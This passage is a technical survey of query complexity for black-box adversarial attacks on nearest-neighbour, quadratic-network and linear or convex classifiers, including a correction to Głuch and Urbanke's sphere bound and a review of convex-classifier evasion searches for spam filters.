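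Linear growth is also the most one could hope for in the plane. Dickerson, Eppstein and Goodrich (2010), in *Cloning Voronoi Diagrams via Retroactive Data Structures*, consider a service that returns the exact location of the stored point nearest to each query. They show that 3n queries are enough to copy a database of n points completely. If the service returns only a unique name for the nearest point, an approximate copy takes about n · log(1/τ) queries, where τ is the permitted error in distance. A classifier with two labels reveals less than either service, but an attacker needs to recover only the boundary between the classes.

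Other learners on the same two lines don't have this property. For instance, an attacker can find a straight separating line with two binary searches, however many samples the learner used.

### A longer line is not the same as more data

In Theorem 2, m determines both the amount of training data and the length of the lines. When m grows with z fixed, the number of samples per unit of length stays the same, and the attacker needs more queries because there is more line to search. The theorem therefore doesn't show that more training data alone makes nearest neighbour more secure against queries.

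Collecting more samples on a fixed pair of lines, by contrast, protects this classifier by removing its errors, and does so long before the number of queries becomes relevant. If the lines are 100 times as long as the distance between them, 500 samples on each give a z of 5. Doubling that to 1,000 on each halves the spacing and raises z to 10. At that density, fewer than one training set in a thousand leaves a gap that any attacker could use, even allowing for the ends of the lines. For the rest, the query complexity is zero because there are no errors to find.

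*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the same effect geometrically. A sample's Voronoi cell is the region of points closer to it than to any other sample. When samples cover a surface densely, their cells are narrow along the surface and long away from it. On the two lines, a typical cell is about one unit wide and reaches half the distance to the other line. An attacker can therefore push an input a long way off the surface before it leaves the cells of the correct class. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) reports the resulting claim that nearest neighbour is naturally robust under certain assumptions. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) applies the idea to other classifiers by letting the attacker used in training move an example anywhere within its cell, instead of within a ball of fixed radius.

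### Higher dimensions

Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest neighbour behaves similarly in higher dimensions. They note that the rule typically needs 2^Θ(d log d) samples in d dimensions, so a query bound proportional to the sample size m would be enormous. If the constant in the exponent were 1, the bound would be 20^20, or about 10^26, in twenty dimensions. They apply this reasoning to data on two concentric spheres and contrast the result with the d² queries conjectured for a quadratic network. They caution that learners with such different sample sizes may not be directly comparable.

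Nobody could store that many samples, so the large bound describes a classifier that can't exist. Other learners can need very large samples too. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) derives the best error rates any learner can guarantee when it assumes only that the label probabilities vary smoothly. If the paper's smoothness and margin exponents are both 1, the part of the excess error that depends on the number of samples n shrinks like n^(−2/(2+d)) in d dimensions. In 100 dimensions, halving it takes 2^51 times as much data. The classes in the paper's tasks can meet, unlike the two lines, but the difficulty of covering a high-dimensional space is the same. In practice people reduce the number of dimensions before they apply nearest neighbour, so the security of the result also depends on the reduction.

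Extending the proof to planes would also need a new idea, because the proof orders the samples along a line and treats the gaps one after another, and points on a plane have no such order. The obvious replacement is to divide the plane into cells and treat distant cells as independent. However, the constant would be even smaller for the same z. With two parallel planes and one sample per unit of area, the straight push succeeds only inside an empty disc of radius 0.894z. For z = 5, the probability of this is about 5 × 10^−28, compared with 1.3 × 10^−4 for the lines.

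There is some evidence that stored points are harder to find in high dimensions. *Learning Nearest-Neighbor Maps from Adaptive Queries* (Black and So, 2026) gives an algorithm that exactly recovers n hidden points from queries that each return the nearest hidden point. It needs at most 2nκ queries, where κ is the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central one without overlapping. This number is 2 on a line, 6 in the plane, 240 in eight dimensions and 196,560 in twenty-four. The algorithm keeps a list of the points found so far and places at most κ queries around each, so that any undiscovered point in its cell would show up.

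In some simple domains, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the dimension. Black and So prove that recovering just two hidden points in a d-dimensional ball takes at least on the order of 2^(0.2075d) queries. But on a sphere, a fixed number of hidden points takes only a fixed number of queries in any dimension. The shape of the domain can matter more than the number of samples, m, and a bound in terms of m alone would not capture this effect. Exact recovery is also harder than the attacker's goal, because the attacker can ignore every sample that doesn't border on a usable error.

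### Evidence from attacks on real classifiers

Głuch and Urbanke cite experiments in which nearest neighbour withstood black-box attacks. One of their sources, *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017), confirms earlier findings that inputs crafted against substitute classifiers of other types don't succeed against nearest neighbour. This supports the theory only weakly. It shows that a neural network, for example, makes errors on different inputs than nearest neighbour does, but the attacker in Theorem 2 knows the learning algorithm and wouldn't choose such a substitute.

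An attacker who has the stored data can do far better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) computes the smallest successful change for the 1-nearest-neighbour rule exactly, by finding the closest point in any Voronoi cell of another class. It points out that attacks on neural networks generally find only an upper limit for this change. For rules that take a majority vote among k neighbours, the number of cells to check grows exponentially with k. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) describes an earlier method that checks only a small set of nearby cells, and notes that even this takes too much computation for real datasets. This difficulty doesn't matter under a query bound, which allows the attacker unlimited computation.

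The nearest neighbour rule can also be robust when the attacker's knowledge is unlimited. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (2024) compares the rule with TRADES, a strong method for training networks on adversarial examples, on 135 two-class image problems from CIFAR10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Nearest neighbour had the higher average accuracy under attack. It also outperformed almost all of 69 robust networks from a public leaderboard when the changes to the images differed slightly from those the networks had trained on. The comparison doesn't measure how an attacker's success grows with the number of queries, so it doesn't test Theorem 2.

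### Noisy labels

The two lines are unusually favourable in that every training label is correct. Wang and colleagues prove that nearest neighbour becomes both accurate and robust as the sample grows if the label is certain at an input and throughout its surroundings. Where an input can have either label, a rule with a fixed number of neighbours k loses all robustness in the limit, because a sample with the other label eventually turns up arbitrarily close to the input. The rule's accuracy can still be high. To regain the robustness of the best possible classifier, they let k grow at least as fast as √(dn log n) for n samples in d dimensions. For a million samples in two dimensions, that is roughly 5,000 neighbours before any constant factor. They consider this impractical and instead propose removing training points until samples with different labels are far apart.

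A white-box attacker can easily fool an unpruned rule on noisy data, but this is also the case in which locality gives the strongest query bound. Suppose that 10 per cent of the training labels on the two lines are wrong, at random, and that z = 200, so that an attacker can move an input by 20 sample spacings. About 40 samples lie within reach of each input, and the probability that at least one of them is mislabelled is 98 per cent, which is the optimal white-box success rate. A map chosen in advance sends each input to a sample that is mislabelled with probability only 10 per cent.

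To reach half the optimum, such a map would have to succeed by chance on 49 per cent of the inputs. Its best strategy is to send each block of about 40 units to a single point, which leaves roughly m/20 independent trials, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. By the Chernoff bound, the probability that 49 per cent of them succeed is about 2^(−0.035m). Theorem 1 then gives about 35,000 queries for m = 1,000,000, at the standard α = 1/2 and with adversarial risk near 1 instead of 10^−22. The drawback is that the classifier has an ordinary risk of 10 per cent.

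## Quadratic networks on concentric spheres

An attacker who has mapped one part of a nearest-neighbour boundary still has to map the rest. Głuch and Urbanke's other main case, a quadratic network, has a single smooth boundary with no independent parts. Here the errors are hard to find because the data look the same from every direction, so the errors are equally likely to lie in any direction.

### The task and the network

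*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task to study adversarial examples where both the data and the learned boundary have exact formulas. Each input is a random point in d dimensions, at distance 1 or 1.3 from the origin with equal probability. The label depends only on this distance, so any threshold between 1 and 1.3 separates the classes.

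The quadratic network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and squares it. The output adds up the squares, multiplies the total by one learned number and adds another. With 500 dimensions and 1,000 hidden units, this makes 500,002 parameters. But the boundary always has the form

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α_d z_d² = 1

where z is the input after a rotation. This is an ellipsoid centred on the origin, whose i-th half-axis has length 1/√αᵢ. The network classifies every input correctly exactly when all coefficients lie between 1/1.69 ≈ 0.592 and 1. If a coefficient exceeds 1, the ellipsoid cuts into the inner sphere, and if one is below 0.592, the ellipsoid bulges out through the outer sphere.

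### Accurate with most coefficients wrong

Gilmer and colleagues trained this network in 500 dimensions. When every training batch contained fresh inputs, 50 million in all, the 500 coefficients all ended up in the correct range. When they limited the training set to a million inputs, 325 coefficients ended up outside it. Even so, 20 million random test inputs produced no errors, and the estimated error rate was about 10^−20. (The caption to a histogram of the coefficients gives 394 wrong ones and an error rate of 10^−11.)

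The estimate comes from the central limit theorem. For a random input on the inner sphere, the left-hand side of the ellipsoid equation is a weighted average of the coefficients, and the network errs only if this average exceeds 1. The error rate on the inner sphere is then about

Φ(μ/σ), with μ = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and σ² = 2 Σ(αᵢ − 1)²

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the coefficients are normally distributed around 0.796, the middle of the correct range, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Nearly half of them are then wrong, but μ is 9.3 standard deviations below zero and the error rate is about 10^−20. A typical input averages over all 500 coefficients, and only a very unusual one lies mostly along the wrong axes.

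A quadratic network with 2,000 input dimensions and 1,000 hidden units can use at most half of all input directions, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated error rates of only 10^−21 on the inner sphere and 10^−9 on the outer one. Training does not necessarily remove such flaws. When they started a network from a perfect ellipsoid and continued training, its average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

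Głuch and Urbanke report that this network has an error rate of 10^−20 and an adversarial risk of 1/2 at ε ≈ 0.18, but the two figures belong to different networks. Gilmer and colleagues measured the average distance of 0.18 on a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million inputs. That network made no errors on 20 million test inputs. For the quadratic network with the normally distributed coefficients above, the nearest error on the inner sphere is about 0.35 from a typical input. Both distances are small compared with those between random inputs. Among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere, the closest pair was 1.25 apart.

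The search for these errors covered only points on the sphere. This restriction matters because an attacker who is allowed to move an input by 0.18 in any direction can cross the true boundary at radius 1.15, where even a perfect classifier changes its answer.

### How far away errors can be

In high dimensions, a classifier with a low error rate can still have errors close to typical inputs. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.045 for d = 500, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to any given equator.

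A spherical cap consists of all points on the sphere whose coordinate in some direction exceeds a height τ. If the cap covers 1 per cent of the sphere, τ is about 2.33/√d, or 0.104 for d = 500. Every point in the half of the sphere on the cap's side of the equator is then within about 0.104 of the cap. The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere implies that no error set of the same size is harder to reach than a cap, so if errors of any shape cover 1 per cent of the sphere, at least half of the sphere lies within about 0.104 of an error.

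More generally, if errors cover a share δ of one sphere and an attacker who knows them can reach them from a share η, then

η ≥ 1 − Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) − ε√d )

up to a small error from treating coordinates as normally distributed. This gives the white-box baseline. An attacker with full knowledge reaches half of the sphere with a move of at most Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)/√d, which is below √(2 ln(1/δ)/d).

Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks of three architectures, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error was close to what it would be if the errors formed a cap of the same size, so the networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

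The limit depends on the shape of the data and is looser for images. For MNIST's handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that covers 1 per cent of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So an MNIST classifier could in principle become much more robust without becoming more accurate.

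### A missing square root

Głuch and Urbanke's 2021 paper gives a different limit for the spheres, ε ≤ O(log(η/δ)/d), which shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d. This limit comes from their 2019 paper, *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, which is mainly about a defence that partitions space at random. The derivation there correctly starts from the isoperimetric inequality, but then assumes that moves of length ε enlarge a cap by a factor of (1 + ε)^d.

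That factor describes how the volume of a ball grows with its radius. A cap at height a initially grows by a factor of about e^(adε), so the assumption fits only caps so small that a is close to 1. At 1 per cent of the sphere in 500 dimensions, the cap grows like e^(52ε), not e^(500ε). The difference in the resulting distances is large:

| Share of the sphere in error (d = 500) | Move that reaches half of the sphere, from cap geometry | The same move if caps grew by (1 + ε)^d |
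|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| 10^−3 | 0.14 | 0.013 |
| 10^−7 | 0.23 | 0.031 |
| 10^−20 | 0.41 | 0.095 |

Głuch and Urbanke conclude from their limit that robustness to moves of constant length requires an error rate exponentially small in d. This is still correct, because √(log(1/δ)/d) stays constant only if log(1/δ) grows in proportion to d. They also conclude that robustness to moves of order 1/√d requires an error rate of 2^(−Ω(√d)), which is wrong. If the errors form a cap covering 1 per cent of the sphere, an attacker with full knowledge and moves of length 1.16/√d can reach an error from only 12 per cent of the sphere, in any high dimension.

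The correction also removes the √d-fold gain they claim for query-bounded security. They prove a query bound for moves of order 1/√d and compare these with moves of order 1/d, which they take to be the most that any classifier with constant error can withstand against an attacker with full knowledge. With the correct geometry, that limit is also of order 1/√d.

### One cap in a random direction

The query bound depends on symmetry. A rotated training set is exactly as likely as the original. If the learner treats all directions alike, rotating the training set rotates the learned ellipsoid in the same way, so every rotation of an error set is as likely as the error set itself. Głuch and Urbanke argue that any reasonable training method has this property. Plain gradient descent has it if the initial weights are drawn without favoring any direction. Adam, which Gilmer and colleagues used, doesn't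 quite have it, because it adjusts the step size separately for each weight and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

Symmetry hides errors only if rotation changes the error set. For instance, a quadratic network whose coefficients average 0.796 has its boundary at a radius of about 1.12 in most directions. The true boundary is at 1.15, so the network is wrong almost everywhere in the shell between them. An attacker with ε = 0.13 can push every inner input straight outwards into this shell without making any queries. A smaller ε, such as the 0.1 that Głuch and Urbanke use elsewhere, is not enough to reach it.

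The exact error set of a quadratic network, the region between a ball and an ellipsoid, is complicated. Głuch and Urbanke replace it with a single cap that covers 1 per cent of one sphere and extends some way inwards and outwards. The cap is equally likely to be on either sphere, and its direction is uniformly random. They set ε equal to the cap's height τ, so for a cap on the inner sphere the best white-box attack succeeds on half of that sphere. All shares below refer to the sphere with the cap.

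Their Lemma 1 shows that no single map is nearly optimal for two caps in almost perpendicular directions x and y. About a quarter of the inputs lie on the near side of both equators and could reach either cap. The nearest point of the caps' overlap is about 1.41τ from the centre, so some inputs can reach either cap but not the overlap. The map can send each of these inputs to only one cap, so each one it sends to the first is missing from the second.

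If these contested inputs make up a share λ of the sphere, the map's success rates for the two directions add up to at most 1 − λ. Each rate would be 1/2 at the optimum, so the map achieves at most a share 1 − λ of the optimum for at least one direction. A map that exceeds this share for y therefore fails for every direction nearly perpendicular to y. In high dimensions almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to y, so P, the largest share of error sets on which one map succeeds, falls exponentially with d. Theorem 1 then implies that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to d.

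The constants in the proof are very weak. The proof counts only directions within π/100, or 1.8 degrees, of a right angle, which gives a bound of about 0.0007 queries per dimension. In 500 dimensions, 48 per cent of random directions fall outside this window, and the bound is zero at the lemma's error probability of κ = 2/3. With the same κ, the bound reaches one query at about d = 950 and ten at about d = 11,800. At the standard κ = 0.01, it is two queries for d = 500.

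The lemma also covers only attackers who want at least about 99.96 per cent of the white-box optimum, because the region that the proof uses to estimate λ contains about 0.04 per cent of the sphere. The threshold is this high partly because the estimate is crude. For exactly perpendicular directions, the contested inputs make up about 12 per cent of the sphere, so the same argument would work for attackers who want more than about 88 per cent.

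### A more direct count

A different argument gives a useful bound at the standard α = 1/2. Let d = 500 and suppose that a fixed map moves a quarter of the inner sphere, half of the white-box optimum, into the cap around some direction u. An input can end up in this cap only if its coordinate along u was already above 0.7/√d or the map moved it by at least 1.62/√d along u. Only 24.2 per cent of inputs start with a coordinate above 0.7/√d, so the map must move at least 0.8 per cent of inputs by 1.62/√d or more along u. Since the map moves no input farther than 2.32/√d, each of these moves is within 46 degrees of u.

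Now let u be random. The map is fixed, so each input's push has a fixed direction, and u falls within 46 degrees of it with probability about 2^−246. The map therefore succeeds for at most a fraction 2^−246/0.008 ≈ 2^−239 of all directions u. Theorem 1 then gives a bound of about 240 queries at κ = 0.01. For larger d, the bound is about half a query per dimension. A cap on the outer sphere gives a slightly higher bound.

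This count also restores part of the √d-fold gain. Let ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000. The cap's height is now only 0.023, so an attacker with full knowledge reaches almost the whole sphere. An attacker who wants half of that still has to choose pushes that point partly towards u, and the count gives a bound of about 390 queries. For a fixed ε, the bound is roughly 3.9/ε² in any high dimension. The cap thus withstands moves longer by a factor of order √d than those an informed attacker needs, but only for a fixed number of queries. Głuch and Urbanke claimed the same resistance for a number of queries proportional to d.

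### Finding the direction

Głuch and Urbanke also give an attack on the single cap. The attacker queries random points on both spheres, keeps the misclassified ones and averages them. Each of these points has a coordinate of at least τ in the direction of the cap. The other coordinates are random and tend to cancel out in the average, which therefore points roughly towards the cap. The attacker then moves every input as far as allowed in that direction.

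"Provable limits on query-bounded attacks against simple classifiers" proves that an attacker can reach half of the white-box optimum with a number of queries proportional to d. For a cap on the inner sphere, the average of the misclassified points has to be within about 45 degrees of the true direction, which takes roughly d/7 such points. Since one random point in 100 is misclassified, the attacker needs about 14d queries per sphere, or 14,000 across both spheres for d = 500. Succeeding on 99 per cent of training sets takes about 19,000 queries, because the number of errors found varies. The attacker can choose all query points in advance.

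The query bound in Lemma 1 and the number of queries this attack uses both grow in proportion to d, but the lemma concerns attackers who want almost all of the optimum, whereas this attack is designed to reach half. Averaging can also reach 99.96 per cent of the optimum, but that takes over 30,000 queries per dimension on each sphere. The order of growth therefore matches at the lemma's target too, but the constants differ by a factor of tens of millions.

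An attacker who adapts its queries needs far fewer queries. It first searches for an error with random points just inside radius 1.15 and radius 1.495, where the cap is wider and catches about 2.2 per cent of points. With about 460 queries, it finds an error in more than 99 per cent of cases. It then uses about 30 more to locate a point on the cap's edge by repeated halving. From there it takes a tiny step along each of the 500 coordinate axes, and each answer reveals the sign of one coordinate of u. The vector of these signs is about 37 degrees from u, and moving inputs along it achieves about 64 per cent of the optimum on the inner sphere.

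This takes about 1,000 queries in total, so the query complexity for a single cap in 500 dimensions, at the standard α and κ, is between about 240 and 1,000.

### From one cap to a trained network

A quadratic network squares everything it computes, so it gives x and −x the same label. Its errors therefore come in opposite pairs, and its error set cannot be a single cap. The misclassified points average to zero, so the averaging attack fails.

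To get closer to the real error set, Głuch and Urbanke consider k caps that together cover 1 per cent of a sphere. They reduce this case to the single cap by a simulation. An attacker who faces one hidden cap adds k − 1 caps of its own and runs the k-cap attack on all k. The attacker knows where its own caps are, so the simulation needs no extra queries. The hidden cap is indistinguishable from the others to the attack, so with probability about 1/k it gets a fair share of the attack's success.

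If the caps have related directions, the attacker can't add independent caps. Instead, it presents k rotated copies of the hidden cap, so each simulated query requires k real queries.

Both reductions need a bound for a single cap against an attacker who wants only 1/(2k) of the optimum and may fail with probability up to 1 − 1/(3k). Głuch and Urbanke assume that this attacker still needs a number of queries proportional to d, for every k up to d. They call this the Cap conjecture and incorrectly remark that Lemma 1 is its k = 1 case. For k = 1 the conjecture concerns attackers who want half of the optimum, and Lemma 1 doesn't cover them.

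The direct count above proves the k = 1 case and extends to every fixed k. With ten caps in 500 dimensions, for example, it gives more than 30 queries. If k grows with d, the count gives only about d/log² k, so the full conjecture remains open.

| Error set | Lower bound on queries | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One cap, nearly all of the optimum | order d | proved by Lemma 1 |
| One cap, half of the optimum | order d | proved by the direct count |
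| k caps with independent directions | order d | proved for fixed k; for growing k it needs the Cap conjecture |
| k caps with related directions | order d/k | as above |
| Errors of a trained quadratic network | order d | conjectured |

The last row also depends on the assumption that a trained network's errors are at least as hard to attack as the caps. Głuch and Urbanke justify this on the grounds that the real error set is more complex. They conjecture it for one cap and for d caps, with independent or related directions. Caps with related directions seem the closest model because the axes of an ellipsoid are perpendicular. But for k = d, the bound in that row is of order d/d, so it no longer grows with the dimension. A separate bound, for networks with exponentially small error, does not depend on replacing the error set with random caps.

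For the upper bound, Głuch and Urbanke expect about d² queries to be enough, because an ellipsoid has about that many parameters. An explicit attack comes close to this. For any unit vector x, the attacker uses repeated halving to find the radius r at which the classifier's output changes in that direction. The value 1/r² is a linear function of the d(d + 1)/2 independent entries of the symmetric matrix that describes the ellipsoid.

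In 500 dimensions, an attacker can recover the ellipsoid almost exactly by making about 20 queries along each of 125,250 suitable directions, or 2.5 million queries in total. This attack works however rare the network's errors are, because it locates the boundary instead of searching for errors. For a trained network whose errors are not exponentially rare, existing proofs leave open whether an attack needs only a handful of queries, as many as 2.5 million, or some number in between.

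### A robust classifier for the same task

The quadratic network is vulnerable because it fits an ellipsoid where a sphere would suffice. A learner that considers only an input's length needs just two training examples, one from each class. It averages their lengths to get a threshold of exactly 1.15. Głuch and Urbanke note in their 2019 paper that this classifier has no adversarial risk for moves of up to 0.15. Its white-box optimum and query complexity are therefore both zero.

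This learner depends on the prior knowledge that only length matters. Głuch and Urbanke (2021) point to a general method by Montasser and colleagues that achieves constant adversarial risk for ellipsoids with O(d⁴) samples. For d = 500, d⁴ is about 6 × 10^10 before any constant factor, whereas the quadratic network became a perfect classifier with 50 million inputs.

A less demanding approach uses the distances between inputs. In 500 dimensions, two inner points are typically 1.41 apart, an inner and an outer point 1.64, and two outer points 1.84. Nearest neighbour fails badly because the closest sample to an outer point is almost always an inner one, unless there are more than 10^160 samples.

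Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, connect all data points that are closer than some threshold and take the second eigenvector of the resulting graph's Laplacian matrix, which assigns similar values to connected points. These values are provably robust if small moves barely change the graph's relevant eigenvalues. On the spheres, a threshold of about 1.53 would connect almost all pairs of inner points and almost no other pairs, so a few hundred unlabelled inputs would show which points belong to the inner sphere.

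## Linear and convex classifiers

A straight line separating the two parallel intervals lacks the local detail that protects nearest neighbour from attack. Two binary searches locate the line, so Głuch and Urbanke expect its query complexity to be constant.

### A learned line on the two intervals

Suppose the intervals are z = 10 apart and the learner returns a line that classifies every training input correctly, running from height 6.3 at the left end of the intervals to height 9.8 at the right end. The attacker starts at the left end and asks for the label at height 5. The answer is −1, so the line must pass above 5. At 7.5 the answer is +1, so the line passes below 7.5. Each query halves the remaining range, and after seven queries the attacker knows that the line passes between 6.25 and 6.33 at the left end. In general, seven queries narrow the range from z to z/128, slightly better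 than a precision of z/100.

Seven more queries do the same at the right end. Because the line is straight, the attacker then knows its height everywhere in between to within z/128. This takes 14 queries in total, regardless of how many samples the learner had. Ten more queries at each end improve the precision by a factor of about a thousand.

An attacker doesn't need these 14 queries. The line in the example lies above height 9 over the last 23 per cent of the upper interval. An attacker who knows the line can push these upper inputs across it with moves of length z/10, but so can one who makes no queries and pushes every upper input straight down. The best direction is perpendicular to the learned line, and a line that separates two long intervals is nearly parallel to them. Pushing straight down is therefore practically ideal for all such lines, except rare ones that are only just within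 reach. Głuch and Urbanke's constant number of queries is only an upper bound, and the query complexity for the line is zero.

A support vector machine, which picks the separating line farthest from the nearest training input on either side, also has a query complexity of zero. If the horizontal ranges of the upper and lower samples overlap, this line runs exactly halfway between the intervals. Every input is then z/2 from the boundary, five times as far as the attacker can move it, so the white-box optimum is zero. The ranges fail to overlap in only 0.8 per cent of cases with five samples on each interval, and in about one case in 90,000 with ten.

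### Reverse-engineering a linear filter

In higher dimensions the attacker usually doesn't know how the boundary is oriented. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek studied this problem in 2005 for attackers such as spammers. A linear spam filter adds up weighted features of a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer starts with an ideal message that the filter blocks and looks for the smallest change that gets it through.

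*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) describes Lowd and Meek's method in two stages. The attacker first takes a message that the classifier lets through and changes it step by step toward the ideal message until the label flips, which gives two messages on either side of the boundary. The attacker then runs one line search per feature to estimate the weights. For example, if the attacker starts from the same message each time and the label flips after a change of 2 units in one feature or 5 units in another, the first weight must be 2.5 times the second.

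This takes on the order of d · L queries for d features and L steps per search, or about 5,000 for 500 features and ten steps each. The attacker needs no more queries once it has the weights. If the cost of a change is the sum of the changes to the features, the lowest-cost evasion alters only the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost.

### Evasion without recovering the boundary

Nelson and colleagues show that the attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary. They study classifiers for which at least one of the two classes is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This family includes linear classifiers, anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere, and filters that block any intersection of half-spaces. It also includes quadratic networks with ellipsoid boundaries if all the coefficients are positive. Recovering an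 arbitrary convex set can take a number of queries exponential in d, so an attacker can't feasibly learn the boundary first for every classifier in the family.

If a is the ideal message and cᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit, sending x instead costs

A(x) = c₁|x₁ − a₁| + … + c_d|x_d − a_d|

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that passes the classifier (strictly, the greatest lower bound on these costs). The attacker wants a message that passes and costs at most 1 + θ times this minimum (Nelson and colleagues write ε for θ). The attacker can succeed without learning most of the boundary, because it needs only one message that meets this goal for every classifier consistent with the answers so far.

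The attacker starts with an upper limit C⁻, the cost of some message that it knows will pass, and a lower limit C⁺, a cost up to which the filter blocks everything. To narrow the range, it tests the geometric mean of the two limits, which halves the logarithm of their ratio. The number of halvings it needs is

L* = ⌈ log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + θ) ) ⌉

If the limits differ by a factor of 1,024 and the tolerance is 1 per cent, L* is 10. A factor of a million would raise it only to 11.

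Suppose the blocked class is convex. The set of all messages that cost at most C is a diamond-shaped body around a. It has 2d corners, each of which changes a single feature in one direction. If the filter blocks all the corners, convexity means that it blocks everything inside as well. Multi-line search uses this fact as follows:

1. Set C to the geometric mean of C⁺ and C⁻, and query the corners at cost C one after another.
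2. If the filter blocks all of them, C becomes the new lower limit.
3. If one of them passes, C becomes the new upper limit and the attacker stops querying at this cost. It also drops every direction in which the filter blocked the corner, since convexity rules out a cheaper evasion there.
4. Repeat until C⁻ is at most 1 + θ times C⁺, and use the cheapest passing message found.

This takes at most 2d · L* queries, which is 10,000 for 500 features and L* = 10. Nelson and colleagues reduce the order of growth from d · L* to L* + d · √L* by rearranging the queries. The attacker first takes about √L* halving steps along a single direction, then tests the other directions at the lower end of the resulting range. If the filter blocks them all, the range shrinks by several halvings at once. Otherwise, the attacker can drop at least one direction. In the example, their bound falls only to about 8,000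 queries because L* is small. With a tolerance of one in 100,000, L* is 20 and the bound falls from 20,000 to about 10,000.

For linear filters, they also propose searching only the directions in which the known passing message differs from the ideal one. This can miss the lowest-cost evasion. Suppose two features have weights 1 and 0.5, changing either by one unit has the same cost, and the score has to fall by 1. The known passing message raises the first feature by 1 and lowers the second by 10, so its score is 4 lower. The lowest-cost evasion lowers the first feature by 1, but the restricted search excludes that direction, so the attacker has to lower the second by 2, at twice the cost. Searching all 2d directions avoids the problem.

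The attacker does not need to know the two starting limits in advance, since it can find either with a modest number of extra queries. The search ignores features that the attacker cannot change. A feature with zero cost to change is harder to handle, because a zero-cost evasion might then lie arbitrarily far away. Real spammers can query only actual emails, and they may not be able to write one with exactly the features the search requires.

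If the passing class is convex instead, testing corners no longer works, because the diamond may touch the passing class in the middle of a face. Nelson and colleagues use a random walk to draw samples from the passing class. The attacker then cuts the class through the centre of the samples and discards the side that leads away from the ideal message. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume. The attack takes on the order of d⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 500 features, d⁵ is about 3 × 10^13, so the attack is efficient only in theory.

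### Two filters with the same answers

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), a shorter account of the same work, also proves that if the blocked class is convex, any attacker needs at least max(d, L*) queries in the worst case. This lower bound assumes that 1 + θ is smaller than C⁻/C⁺, since otherwise the known passing message is already good enough.

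For the first part, suppose the attacker makes fewer than d queries, and the filter blocks those that cost less than C⁻ and passes the rest. One filter consistent with these answers blocks exactly the messages that cost less than C⁻, so every evasion costs at least C⁻. Another blocks only the messages that cost at most C⁺, the blocked queries, and whatever convexity adds between them. Fewer than d points lie in a common plane of lower dimension, so they can't surround the small body of messages that cost at most C⁺. In three dimensions, for instance, two blocked queries stretch this body but leave some of its surface exposed. Messages just beyond the exposed surface get through at a cost barely above C⁺.

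A good evasion of the second filter costs at most (1 + θ) · C⁺. This is less than C⁻, so the first filter blocks that message. No message is a good evasion of both filters, and the attacker can't tell which one it faces.

For the second part, the filter's answers are chosen so that each one shrinks the logarithm of C⁻/C⁺ by at most half. After fewer than L* queries, the answers are still consistent with two filters whose minimal costs differ by more than a factor of 1 + θ. For 500 features and L* = 10, the worst-case number of queries is therefore between 500 and about 8,000.

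### How the count depends on the norm

These attacks on a convex blocked class rely on a cost that adds up the changes to the features, known as an ℓ1 cost. Its diamond has only 2d corners. Głuch and Urbanke measure moves by Euclidean distance, for which the set of all messages up to a given cost is a round ball with no corners. For this cost and a convex blocked class, Nelson and colleagues prove that an attacker needs at least

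( (1 + θ)² / ((1 + θ)² − 1) )^((d−2)/2)

queries in the worst case. For 500 features, the bound depends on the permitted cost as follows:

| Permitted cost, as a multiple of the minimum | Lower bound on queries |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2 × 10^189 |
| 2 | 10^31 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^12 |
| 5 | 26,000 |
| 10 | 12 |

The proof again compares two filters. The first blocks everything inside a ball of radius C⁻. The second also blocks every query inside the ball, but a flat cut removes a part of the ball that contains no queries, so an evasion exists there, closer to the center. To rule out every such cut, the attacker needs a blocked query within a certain angle of every direction. The angle is 60 degrees if the attacker accepts an evasion at twice the minimum distance from the center, and 25 degrees at 1.1 times the minimum. In 500 dimensions, a cone of either width covers only a tiny share of all directions.

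An attacker who accepts √d times the minimal cost, about 22 times for 500 features, can use the ordinary corner search. The proofs do not settle how many queries are needed between these extremes. For other ℓp costs with p > 1, an exponential bound holds at least for small tolerances. Costs with p < 1 are as easy as ℓ1, because the same corners suffice. These results assume that the blocked class is convex. If the passing class is convex instead, the randomised method works for every ℓp cost with p ≥ 1, including Euclidean distance.

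### Worst case and average case

Nelson and colleagues' lower bounds show that, for any given attacker, some classifier in the family is hard to attack, without considering how that classifier was produced. Głuch and Urbanke instead measure an attacker's success over the random training sets of one learner. An attack that works against every classifier in a family also works against whichever one the learner returns, so upper bounds carry over to Głuch and Urbanke's setting to the extent that the two definitions of success agree. Lower bounds do not carry over, because the learner may never return the hard classifiers.

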